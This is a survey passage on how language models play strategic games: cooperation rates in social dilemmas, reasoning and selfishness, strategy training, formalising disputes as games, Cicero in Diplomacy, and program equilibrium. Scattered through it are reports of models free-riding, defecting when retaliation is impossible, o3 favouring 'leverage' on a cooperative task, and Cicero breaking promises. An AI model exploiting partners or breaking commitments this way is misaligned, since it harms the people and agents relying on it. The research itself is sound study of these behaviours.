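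Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often got "always cooperate" (31.7%). Games with Arabic prompts had the most constant defectors, followed by games with Vietnamese prompts. The percentages are less precise than they look, because three of the four strategies produce the same moves when both players cooperate for all ten rounds. Huynh and colleagues gave such games every label that fits.

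### What newer models do

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that they were fairly similar in skill but varied much more in how often they cooperated. Scores for strategic depth, based on games such as the beauty contest, ran from 0.54 to 0.90, and coordination rates ran from 0.62 to 0.85. In social dilemmas, where everyone ends up worse off if all players choose selfishly, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate in about 37% of prisoner's dilemmas that they play once. Cooperation showed no common trend over time. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

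The models also differed in how they ended a ten-round game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not reason backwards from the end.

The models' overall cooperation rates are harder to compare because they didn't all face the same opponents. Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, whereas the cheaper models also played one another. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its overall rate depends on whom it played. The difference in opponents could explain part of the gap between Anthropic's large and small models, but not GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because that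 model cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts similar games into realistic stories. GPT-5.1 went through 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks, selected those that involve several parties, matched them to games and wrote the scenarios, of which 1,535 passed a quality check. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly while a rival state makes the same choice. Each model played both sides. The table shows, for six of the 15 models, the percentage of results with the highest possible total payoff.

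| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the sexes | Stag hunt | Coordination | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 68 | 70 | 91 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 44 | 84 | 78 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 40 | 31 | 81 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 57 | 85 | 89 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 79 | 57 | 31 | 92 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 50 | 20 | 88 | 35 |
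| Average of all 15 | 47 | 77 | 47 | 57 | 80 | 61 |

A low score doesn't always mean poor reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast nearly always chose the dominant action in the prisoner's dilemma, which is harmful but doesn't show a misunderstanding of the game. In the stag hunt, hunting hare is sensible for a player who doubts that the other will hunt stag. The clearest failure is in the battle of the sexes, where the models averaged 47%, while two players who each tossed a coin would match half the time.

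The wording of a game still affects how models play it. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, models played the equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often and reached the best joint outcome 10.6 points less often. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. In the coordination games, models shown the payoffs matched 85% of the time, but shuffling the order of the options cut this by 10.5 points, because part of their apparent skill came from a habit of picking the first option.

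The researchers also added institutions to the stories. With a trusted mediator who recommends actions, six models reached the best outcome 31 percentage points more often. Binding contracts added only 3 points overall, and in the game of chicken they raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, as models that expected the other driver to swerve often drove straight on. Non-binding messages raised the crash rate to 26%.

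Larger groups are a harder test. Liu and colleagues illustrate their test with six scholars deciding whether to attend a conference. The trip is worth 1 to the first scholar, 2 to the second and so on up to 6, plus 0.5 for each other person who attends, and it costs 4.4. In equilibrium, scholars 3 to 6 attend. Scholar 3 gains 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1, while scholar 2 would lose 0.4 by joining them. In the experiment, 50 GPT-5 agents had to predict attendance at different prices. They guessed too low when the price was low and too high when it was high, and their guesses stayed scattered. Seeing past attendance helped only when it followed a steady trend. To calculate the equilibrium, a scholar must know what the trip is worth to everyone else, but Liu and colleagues don't list this among the things a scholar knows. If the agents didn't know it either, some of their error wasn't a failure of reasoning.

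Most of these models are now at least a generation old. The programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for Overcooked V2, described earlier, coordinated almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with copies of themselves.

### Does more reasoning make models selfish?

The dispute is mostly about public goods games. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each. Whatever they put into a common pot doubles, and all four share it equally. If everyone contributes all their tokens, each ends with 20. If one player keeps their tokens while the rest contribute, that player ends with 10 + 15 = 25 and the others with 15. Each token contributed returns only half a token to the player who gave it, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy.

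*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models in a single-round game of this kind, in which they could contribute everything or nothing. The table shows how many times out of 100 they contributed.

| Developer | Model without reasoning | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Flash Thinking: 2 |
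| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | with extended thinking: 93 |

Prompting GPT-4o to think in 15 steps had a similar effect, cutting its contributions from 96% to 33%. In groups of four that played ten rounds, players averaged 3,932 points if all were GPT-4o and 740 if all were o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but each additional o1 lowered the group's total.

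In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds and let them join an institution whose members could reward or punish one another. Out of 20 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 on average and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4. But contributions from o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its agents still earned less at the high setting than at the low one, 37 tokens a round compared with 44. At the high setting, most contributions were large, but 30% were close to nothing.

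Reasoning models sometimes withhold help even when giving it has no downside for them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private notes during a task where the agents were supposed to cooperate.

Later comparisons weaken the case that reasoning itself makes models less cooperative. Affonso's data include two models with and without a thinking mode. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. These comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning better than comparing GPT-4o with o1, which differ in many other ways. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning versions of Claude 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 all cooperated a little over half the time.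 Their choices depended mainly on how the other player behaved and, to a lesser extent, on that player's reputation.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compared 41 open models in six group games. On a scale from 0 for the best collective outcome to 1 for the selfish equilibrium, reasoning models were 0.02 closer to the selfish end, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.11. The interval does not rule out a moderate selfish effect. Prompting models to reason step by step made no difference, while prompting them to consider what others think made them slightly more cooperative. In the public goods game, only 2.4% of play came near the best outcome, so there was little cooperation for reasoning to reduce.

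Cooperation can also fall sharply even when a model answers without written reasoning. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B answered this way and cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round, but only 25% when it saw 80. Gemma 3 12B cooperated 100% of the time whether it saw one round or 80.

The early drop in cooperation is real, since two teams found it in different games, but it doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. A model that works through a public goods game will discover that free-riding gives it a higher payoff. Whether it free-rides seems to depend on what its training has taught it to value. In Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas and DeepSeek V3.2 in 8%, although both wrote out their reasoning. Across the four models whose reasoning the researchers analysed, arguments about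 total welfare were more common before good joint outcomes, and arguments about maximising one's own payoff were more common before bad ones.

### Training models to play better

The simplest way to train a model for strategy is self-play with a reward for winning, which is roughly what two systems, SPIRAL and MARSHAL, use. A win doesn't show which of the model's thoughts were good, however, so He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, also reward a model for understanding its opponent. Training works as follows:

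1. Before each move, the agent thinks freely and then writes four short statements: what the opponent was trying to do last turn, what the opponent expects it to do now, what it intends, and what the opponent will do next.
2. A copy of the original model compares three of these with the record. It compares the first with the opponent's own statement of intent, the second with the opponent's own prediction, and the fourth with the opponent's actual next move. Each match gets a score from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 average 0.6.
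3. The agent makes several attempts at the same turn, and the program measures each score against the others. If the attempts average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/0.2 = +0.5.
4. The program adds this number, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the usual signal from the game, which is how far the agent's later rewards exceed the average. Training then reinforces attempts with a high total.

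Only one attempt per turn becomes the real move, but the program compares every attempt's prediction with the opponent's reply to that move. An attempt that chose a different move can therefore get a low score even if it correctly predicted how the opponent would have replied to its move.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn's three-card poker and a reduced version of Hanabi. They then tested each trained agent on a larger game of the same kind. The table gives scores out of 100. Where the order of play matters, scores are averaged over moving first and second. The tic-tac-toe and Connect Four scores are against the stronger of two opponents.

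| Game | Before training | After training | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (trained) | 67.9 | 75.4 | 84.6 |
| Connect Four (new) | 60.6 | 72.6 | 84.5 |
| Kuhn poker (trained) | 70.4 | 92.3 | 82.1 |
| Leduc poker (new) | 58.8 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Mini Hanabi (trained) | 58.5 | 80.2 | 86.0 |
| Simple Hanabi (new) | 55.5 | 68.6 | 72.8 |

The gains carry over to the new games, though they shrink by about half in poker and Hanabi. Without the reward for understanding the opponent, the agent made little progress in mini Hanabi. But the new games are closely related to the training games, and none is a social dilemma. When Piche and colleagues trained models on their own payoffs in social dilemmas, the models became greedy. Better play in poker or Hanabi therefore doesn't guarantee better behaviour where interests partly conflict.

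The poker scores also don't measure exploitability. The test opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, so many bad habits don't lower an agent's score. In the earlier example from Kuhn poker, a player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding when the opponent bluffs with a third of their jacks. An agent that always folds the queen would get the same score as one that mixes correctly, but an opponent who noticed the habit would bluff with every jack.

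### What the tests leave out

The prisoner's dilemma and the beauty contest appear often in models' training data. A model could guess 22 in the beauty contest because that data shows how people play, without reasoning about its actual opponents. Researchers try to disguise the games. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with random letters, but kept the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Li and Shirado didn't tell their models that the game would repeat, because the models might reproduce published advice on repeated games. Cobben and colleagues' stories hide the games' structure better, but GPT-5.1 wrote and checked the stories and was then tested on them. Two people who classified 30 of the stories agreed on 26.

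A model's explanation of its choice doesn't settle whether it reasoned or remembered. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), the model GLM 5.3's written reasoning matched its behaviour in most settings. But it treated a partner connected with video games noticeably differently than other models did, and its reasoning didn't clearly give that connection as the cause. The paper recommends studying what models choose as well as what they write, especially because companies often show only summaries of their models' reasoning.

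Behaviour in two-choice games is also weak evidence of how well a model will perform on long tasks with tools. Kumar and colleagues tested whether models' behaviour in games predicted how well teams of agents analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that took more from a shared pool in one game wrote reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality. Other links were inconsistent. Models that made more effort in a game where the weakest member sets everyone's payoff wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Taking more from a common resource predicted better-written reports, but taking more in a nearly identical game with punishment predicted worse-written ones. Large opposite effects like these often appear when two measures are so closely correlated that a regression can't separate their effects. The analysis also treats 3,473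 test conditions as independent observations, although the game scores differ only between 41 models, so it probably overstates its precision.

Some benchmarks use tasks closer to real work. GLEE, by Eilam Shapira and colleagues (2024), has agents bargain, negotiate and persuade in ordinary language, and measures each agent's own gain as well as the efficiency and fairness of the result. In EconEvals, by Sara Fish and colleagues (2025), agents handle purchasing, scheduling and pricing in unfamiliar settings that they must learn by trial and error. EconEvals generates new tasks at adjustable levels of difficulty, so a model can't rely on remembered answers. It separately tests choices with no right answer, such as trading efficiency against equality, to keep a model's values from counting as skill.

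## Can a situation described in words be turned into a game and solved?

Language models can read an account of a dispute, but they often choose poor moves in it. Solvers choose good moves, but they need exact rules and payoffs, and real disputes arrive as emails and conversations. Several research groups therefore split the work:

1. A language model reads the description and writes the players, their moves, what each player knows and the payoffs in a formal language.
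2. A checker runs the result. If the code has errors or the game gets stuck, the model sees the error message and tries again.
3. A solver computes a strategy for each player.
4. The language model turns the strategy back into words. The call for papers for the AAMAS workshop on this subject contrasts a solver's output, an optimal offer of $5, with what a person might say: "I'll give you $5 and nothing more; take it or leave it."

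Some researchers call the formal game a strategic world model, because an agent can use it to work out where each move would lead before making one.

### A used car in two rounds

Suppose Sara would sell her car for anything above $7,000, and Bill would pay up to $10,000. Sara asks for either $8,000 or $9,000. Bill can accept, or he can come back in a week with a final offer of either $7,500 or $8,500, which Sara can accept or refuse. Waiting costs Bill $1,000 in car hire but costs Sara nothing.

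Payoffs are in thousands of dollars. If there is a sale, Sara gets the price minus 7, and Bill gets 10 minus the price, minus 1 if he waited. Without a sale, Sara gets 0, and Bill gets -1 if he waited and 0 otherwise. In the tree below, Sara's payoff comes first.

- Sara asks $9,000
  - Bill accepts: 2, 1
  - Bill returns with $7,500
    - Sara accepts: 0.5, 1.5
    - Sara refuses: 0, −1
  - Bill returns with $8,500
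    - Sara accepts: 1.5, 0.5
    - Sara refuses: 0, −1
- Sara asks $8,000
  - Bill accepts: 1, 2
  - Bill returns with $7,500 or $8,500: the same four endings as above

The solver works backwards:

1. A week later, Sara accepts either offer, because both are worth more to her than keeping the car.
2. If Bill waits, he therefore offers $7,500 and gets 1.5. This is better than accepting $9,000, which gives him 1, but worse than accepting $8,000, which gives him 2.
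3. If Sara asks $9,000, she ends up selling for $7,500 and gets 0.5. If she asks $8,000, Bill accepts and she gets 1. So she asks $8,000.

Sara might do better by announcing that she will refuse $7,500 next week. If Bill believed her, he would accept $9,000 now, and this pair of strategies is also a Nash equilibrium. But when the time came, refusing would leave Sara 0.5 worse off. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, excludes such empty threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point in the tree onward. *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025) recommends building this kind of analysis into language-model agents, partly because people can then trace how an agent reached its decision.

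### Translating descriptions

*Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) presents GAMA, a system from the Royal Holloway group behind the "Strategic AI" tutorial. GAMA uses a language model to translate descriptions into Prolog, a programming language that consists of logical facts and rules. It shows the model one example, a prisoner's dilemma in which one line of code states that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The model then gets up to five attempts to translate a new description into valid Prolog. The resulting program plays a copy of itself through every combination of moves, and GAMA compares the payoffs with the correct ones. If the description gives no numbers, GAMA checks only that the payoffs are in the right order for that type of game.

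The test set had 110 descriptions of five games with two players and two moves each. Most were retellings, such as a prisoner's dilemma between two politicians. The table shows the percentage of translations that passed each check.

| Description | Model | Valid Prolog | Runs without error | Correct payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With numbers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 88 | 86 |
| With numbers | GPT-4o | 100 | 90 | 86 |
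| Without numbers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 79 | 67 |
| Without numbers | GPT-4o | 100 | 91 | 68 |

Almost all the translations were valid code, but when the descriptions had no numbers, about a third of the translations described the wrong game. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) notes that the approach is also limited to two-player games that fit in a payoff table, and that someone has to write the validation procedure by hand for each type of game.

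Game trees cover more situations. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) had models write code for Gambit, a free program that draws game trees and computes their equilibria. The models had the most trouble with hidden information. In the car example, suppose waiting costs some buyers $2,000 instead of $1,000. Those buyers would accept $9,000, but Sara can't tell whether Bill is one of them. If q is the probability that he is, asking $9,000 gives her 2q + 0.5(1 − q) on average, in thousands of dollars, and asking $8,000 gives her 1. She should ask $9,000 only if q is above 1/3. The tree has to place Sara's two possible positions in one information set. Otherwise, the solver will let her charge each kind of buyer a different price, as if she knew Bill's cost.

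Deng and colleagues therefore split the translation into two stages. The model first works out which positions a player can't tell apart, and then writes the whole game tree. Given five attempts at each of 11 games with hidden information, GPT-4o translated two games correctly at least once without the first stage, and all 11 with it. It was still unreliable on these games, succeeding in 40 of 55 attempts, compared with 35 of 35 on seven games without hidden information. It translated Kuhn's three-card poker, the largest game, correctly in two of five attempts. Memorization probably doesn't explain the successes, because three of the 18 games were new and GPT-4o translated them correctly in 14 of 15 attempts.

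The same method translated all 112 descriptions in an earlier version of the Royal Holloway test set, 102 of them on the first attempt and ten on the second. But the researchers checked each translation by hand and stopped at the first correct one. A user who doesn't already know the right game can't tell when to stop, so the first-attempt rate of 91% is more informative than the final 100%.

Google DeepMind's free Python package strategicwm, available on PyPI, is meant to model arbitrary everyday situations as games. In one of its two methods, separate language-model agents determine whose turn it is, what that player can do, what each player knows, whether the game has ended and what each player gets. Adding a single branching point to the game tree this way can take about three model calls. The other method writes the whole tree in one call, which is faster and cheaper but sometimes leaves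 out more of the situation. Users can pass either tree to OpenSpiel, a collection of games and algorithms for learning and search (*OpenSpiel*, 2019). The package's documentation gives no success rates, and it is hard to say what a correct tree would be for an open-ended situation.

### Letting a solver choose what to say

A conversation has too many possible sentences for a game tree. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, made the tree manageable by treating instructions to the language model as the moves:

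1. At each turn, a player chooses from a short menu of instructions, such as "assertive" or "submissive".
2. The language model writes a message that follows the instruction. Since its wording varies, the tree treats the message as a chance event.
3. When the conversation ends, another language model reads it and assigns the payoffs.
4. A solver based on counterfactual regret minimisation computes how often to choose each instruction at each point.

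They tested this on 200 generated games each of scheduling meetings, trading fruit and debating. When both players had been using the model without guidance, a player who switched to the solver's advice gained an average of 0.037 in scheduling, 0.038 in trading and 0.106 in debates, which the judge scored 0 or 1. When both players followed the solver, a player who switched to something else gained about a quarter as much, so the advice was close to an equilibrium.

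This is an equilibrium of the game as the judging model scored it. On simple exchanges with known values, the judge's errors were often below 10%, but a solver can still favour instructions that happen to get high scores from the judge. The messages also don't always follow the instructions. In debates, a separate model recognised the intended style of argument in 75 of 100 messages. Building the game trees also takes a lot of computation, because a language model has to write new text for each branch.

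Gemp and colleagues expanded the menu of instructions by using policy-space response oracles to look for new ones that did well against the current mixture. In fruit trading, the method added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" to the original "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any".

### Cicero

Cicero, which a team at Meta presented in the journal *Science* in 2022, had already combined dialogue with planning. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Promises aren't binding. Programmers had coded the rules by hand, so Cicero didn't need to translate a description into a game. It did need to connect its messages to its moves:

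1. Cicero predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation so far.
2. Its planner refined these predictions and chose a move for Cicero in response.
3. The planner gave the language model an "intent", which consisted of Cicero's planned move and a move it wanted from the other player. The language model wrote a message to match.
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or would have harmed Cicero's position.
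5. New messages from the other players changed the predictions, and Cicero planned again.

The intent kept the language model from freely promising moves that the planner had not chosen. Cicero still sometimes broke promises by changing its plan after sending a message.

Cicero also had to play in a way that people would understand. Agents that learn only from self-play may develop conventions that people don't share, as happened in Hanabi, while agents that only imitate people copy their mistakes. Jacob, in *Building Strategic AI Agents for Human-centric Multi-agent Systems*, describes a compromise called piKL, which maximises

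expected payoff − λ × (distance from human play).

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets how heavily it counts. If the payoffs of the moves are fixed, the best choice is to play each move with probability proportional to h × e^(u/λ), where h is how often people play it and u is its payoff. Suppose people support an ally 80% of the time and betray them 20% of the time, and the payoff is 1 for support and 2 for betrayal. The planner betrays the ally about 40% of the time with λ = 1 and about 65% of the time with λ = 0.5. As λ grows, the planner's betrayal rate approaches the human rate of 20%.

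In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. This shows that planning and dialogue can work together when the rules are known exactly, but it is little evidence about whether a machine can write down the rules of an unfamiliar dispute.

### Where translation goes wrong

Models invent payoffs more often than anything else. GAMA's worst results were for descriptions of matching pennies without numbers, where only 34% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's translations and 30% of GPT-4o's had suitable payoffs. Mensfelt and colleagues suggest that some descriptions stated who won but not that the other player lost, so the models had to guess the loser's payoff.

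A guess of this kind can determine the solution, even when the solver calculates correctly. Suppose the description of the car sale says only that Bill would rather not wait. If the language model sets the cost of waiting below $500, the solver has Bill wait and buy the car for $7,500. Between $500 and $1,500, he pays $8,000 immediately. Above $1,500, he pays $9,000. An agent could solve the game for a range of costs to see whether the guess matters, or ask Bill what waiting would cost him.

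Missing moves are harder to notice, because the incomplete game still runs and no check of the code would reveal the omission. Suppose Bill can buy a similar car elsewhere today for $7,800. That would give him a payoff of 2.2, more than the 2 he gets by accepting Sara's $8,000 offer. If the tree leaves out this option, Sara follows the solver's strategy and loses the sale.

Even a complete tree can mislead if the players have different games in mind. Hypergame theory represents this by giving each player a separate version of the game. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses the example of rock-paper-scissors where one player doesn't know that scissors is allowed. With the usual scoring, paper looks unbeatable to this player, and an opponent who knows this can win every round. In the simplest hypergames, neither player realises that their views differ.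 More complex ones also include what each player believes about the other's version.

*Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) starts from behaviour that looks irrational, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and tries to explain it. A logic program generates versions of the game that the players might have in mind and keeps those in which their moves make sense. The program can find many explanations. For example, if both players strictly rank the four outcomes, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for a quarter of all possible pairs of rankings. Narrowing the list requires evidence about what the players actually believed.

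### Is it better than reasoning in plain text?

Alternatively, a model can reason through the situation in words. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) used worked examples to show the model how to search the possible moves, value the outcomes and form beliefs about hidden information. Zhang (2026), in *Generative Gamer*, trained a model with rewards for the quality of each reasoning step, and it outperformed other language models at tic-tac-toe and Leduc poker, a small poker variant.

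*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro either chose moves itself or wrote a program for the game, which a search algorithm used to simulate 1,000 continuations before choosing each move. Both players had the written rules and records of five matches, which were also used to test the program. The program with search beat or matched Gemini's own play in nine of ten games, four of which were invented for the study. In the five games without hidden information, it played about as well as a search that used the true rules.

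The results were less convincing for complicated card games. After 500 model calls, the gin rummy program still mispredicted between a fifth and a quarter of the test moves. It beat Gemini anyway, largely because Gemini often forfeited by failing to make a valid move in time.

Playing well from text alone remains difficult when a player has to randomise. *GENSTRAT* (2026) gave models the same decision ten times at points where the equilibrium mixes several actions, and none mixed them in the right proportions. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) cites a poker test in which GPT-5.3, at its highest reasoning setting, lost about 16 big blinds per 100 hands relative to a near-equilibrium strategy, similar to the margin by which Libratus beat professionals in 2017. The paper proposes converting solver strategies into readable decision rules that a language model can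 learn from.

For games with fixed, written rules, the evidence favours turning the rules into a program and searching it for good moves. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) did this on a larger scale, converting 360 written game descriptions into playable programs. Small models can also learn at least part of the task. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to write better game programs, although hidden information remained difficult.

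The case is much weaker for real disputes. Unlike a board game, a quarrel over a car usually has no official rules and no recorded games that can expose mistakes in a program. Serapio and colleagues had a stronger language model write about five short scenarios per game from the rules, to use in place of recorded games. If that model misreads the rules in the same way as the model that writes the program, the test won't catch the error. Gemp and colleagues compared guided and unguided conversations, but with simulated players and a language model as judge. Most of these experiments also used models that are now several generations old. Newer models probably write better programs, but they also reason better without them.

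A formal game is useful in practice even when its solution is uncertain, because people can see its assumptions and correct them. Bill may not be able to follow a solver's calculation, but he can see that the game tree lists his cost of waiting as $1,000 and say whether that is right.

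## What changes when the players are programs that can be copied and read?

The solution to the used-car example is the same whether Bill and Sara are people or programs. But people can do things to a program that they can't do to each other, and each of these breaks an assumption that game theorists usually make.

| What people can do to a program | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| Copy it | Players choose independently of one another |
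| Read its code | Opponents can't see a player's strategy and respond to it |
| Simulate it | A player who is asked to move knows that the game is real |
| Delete it | The same players stay in the game, so others can punish them later |
| Erase its memory | Players remember what they knew and did before |
| Fix its behaviour in code | Players can change their minds whenever that pays |

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) argue in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that game theory needs new foundations for players that are programs that can be copied and read. They also argue that some of the ways these programs differ from the usual players allow cooperation where the standard theory rules it out.

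### Programs that read each other

Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used earlier. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs a move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this game of choosing programs, in which neither player gains by submitting a different one.

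Ann and Ben could both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Each program finds a match and cooperates, so both players get 3. If Ann submits any other program, Ben's defects and she gets at most 1. This sustains cooperation in a single round because Ann can't switch to defection without changing Ben's move, as she could in the ordinary game.

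Letting programs read each other's code makes fair cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because two programs that always defect are best responses to each other. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players' strategies can reach, as long as each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, so there is also an equilibrium in which Ben always cooperates and Ann cooperates half the time, which gives her 4 on average and him 1.5.

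The exact-match program is also fragile. Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space in one program is enough to stop two such programs from cooperating, as is rewriting one with the same logic as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Looser text checks are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which programs looked for particular words in an opponent's code, and he thought the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

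### Simulating the opponent

A program could instead run the opponent's code and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small chance of stopping:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and make the same move.

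Suppose Ann and Ben both submit this program with ε = 0.01. Ann's program simulates Ben's, which simulates Ann's, and so on. At each level, the program has a 1% chance of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain is certain to end. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the one it simulated, so Ann's and Ben's programs always cooperate.

Counting Ann's own program as the first level, the chain has exactly n levels with probability (1 − ε)^(n−1) × ε. The average is 1/ε levels, or 100 in this example, and about one chain in a hundred has more than 458.

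If Ann switches to a program that always defects, Ben's program cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise copies her defection. She averages 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 instead of 3. Defecting only some of the time doesn't raise her average either, as long as ε is at most 1/3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent. The two programs can differ in wording, programming language or ε and still cooperate.

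With three players, this method may never finish. When ε = 0.01, a program that simulates both of the others starts 1.98 further runs on average, so the average number of runs grows to about 926 after ten levels. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it moves without simulating. Otherwise, it simulates the programs with numbers removed from the start of the list, so their counts are lower and every branch eventually stops. Such programs can reach nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, but Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation-based programs can't reach all of these without a shared list.

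### Proving what the opponent will do

A program can also look for a mathematical proof of what its opponent will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this idea for programs with unlimited computing time. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that check only proofs of up to k characters. One such program, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, so a defector can never exploit it.

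When two DUPOCs meet, each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which seems circular. Critch and his coauthors put the question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect. In fact both cooperate if k is large enough. The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It states that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

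1. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If P has a proof of at most k characters, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the reverse of DUPOC. The same argument shows that two CUPODs defect against each other, even though their rule looks friendlier, because they find a proof that they will both defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs built on different principles can still cooperate, as proof-based programs do with Oesterheld's simulating program.

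Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems, including what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answered this one with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. In the proof system they chose, the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

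They made progress on three more of the problems:

- DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. It turns out to defect against everyone, so DUPOC defects against it. Critch and colleagues had stated that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which is wrong.
- PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate with it and defect against constant defectors. A version with a limited proof search exists.
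- CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Its result against CUPOD is still unknown, and depends on how long a proof has to be to show that the proof system has no short contradictions.

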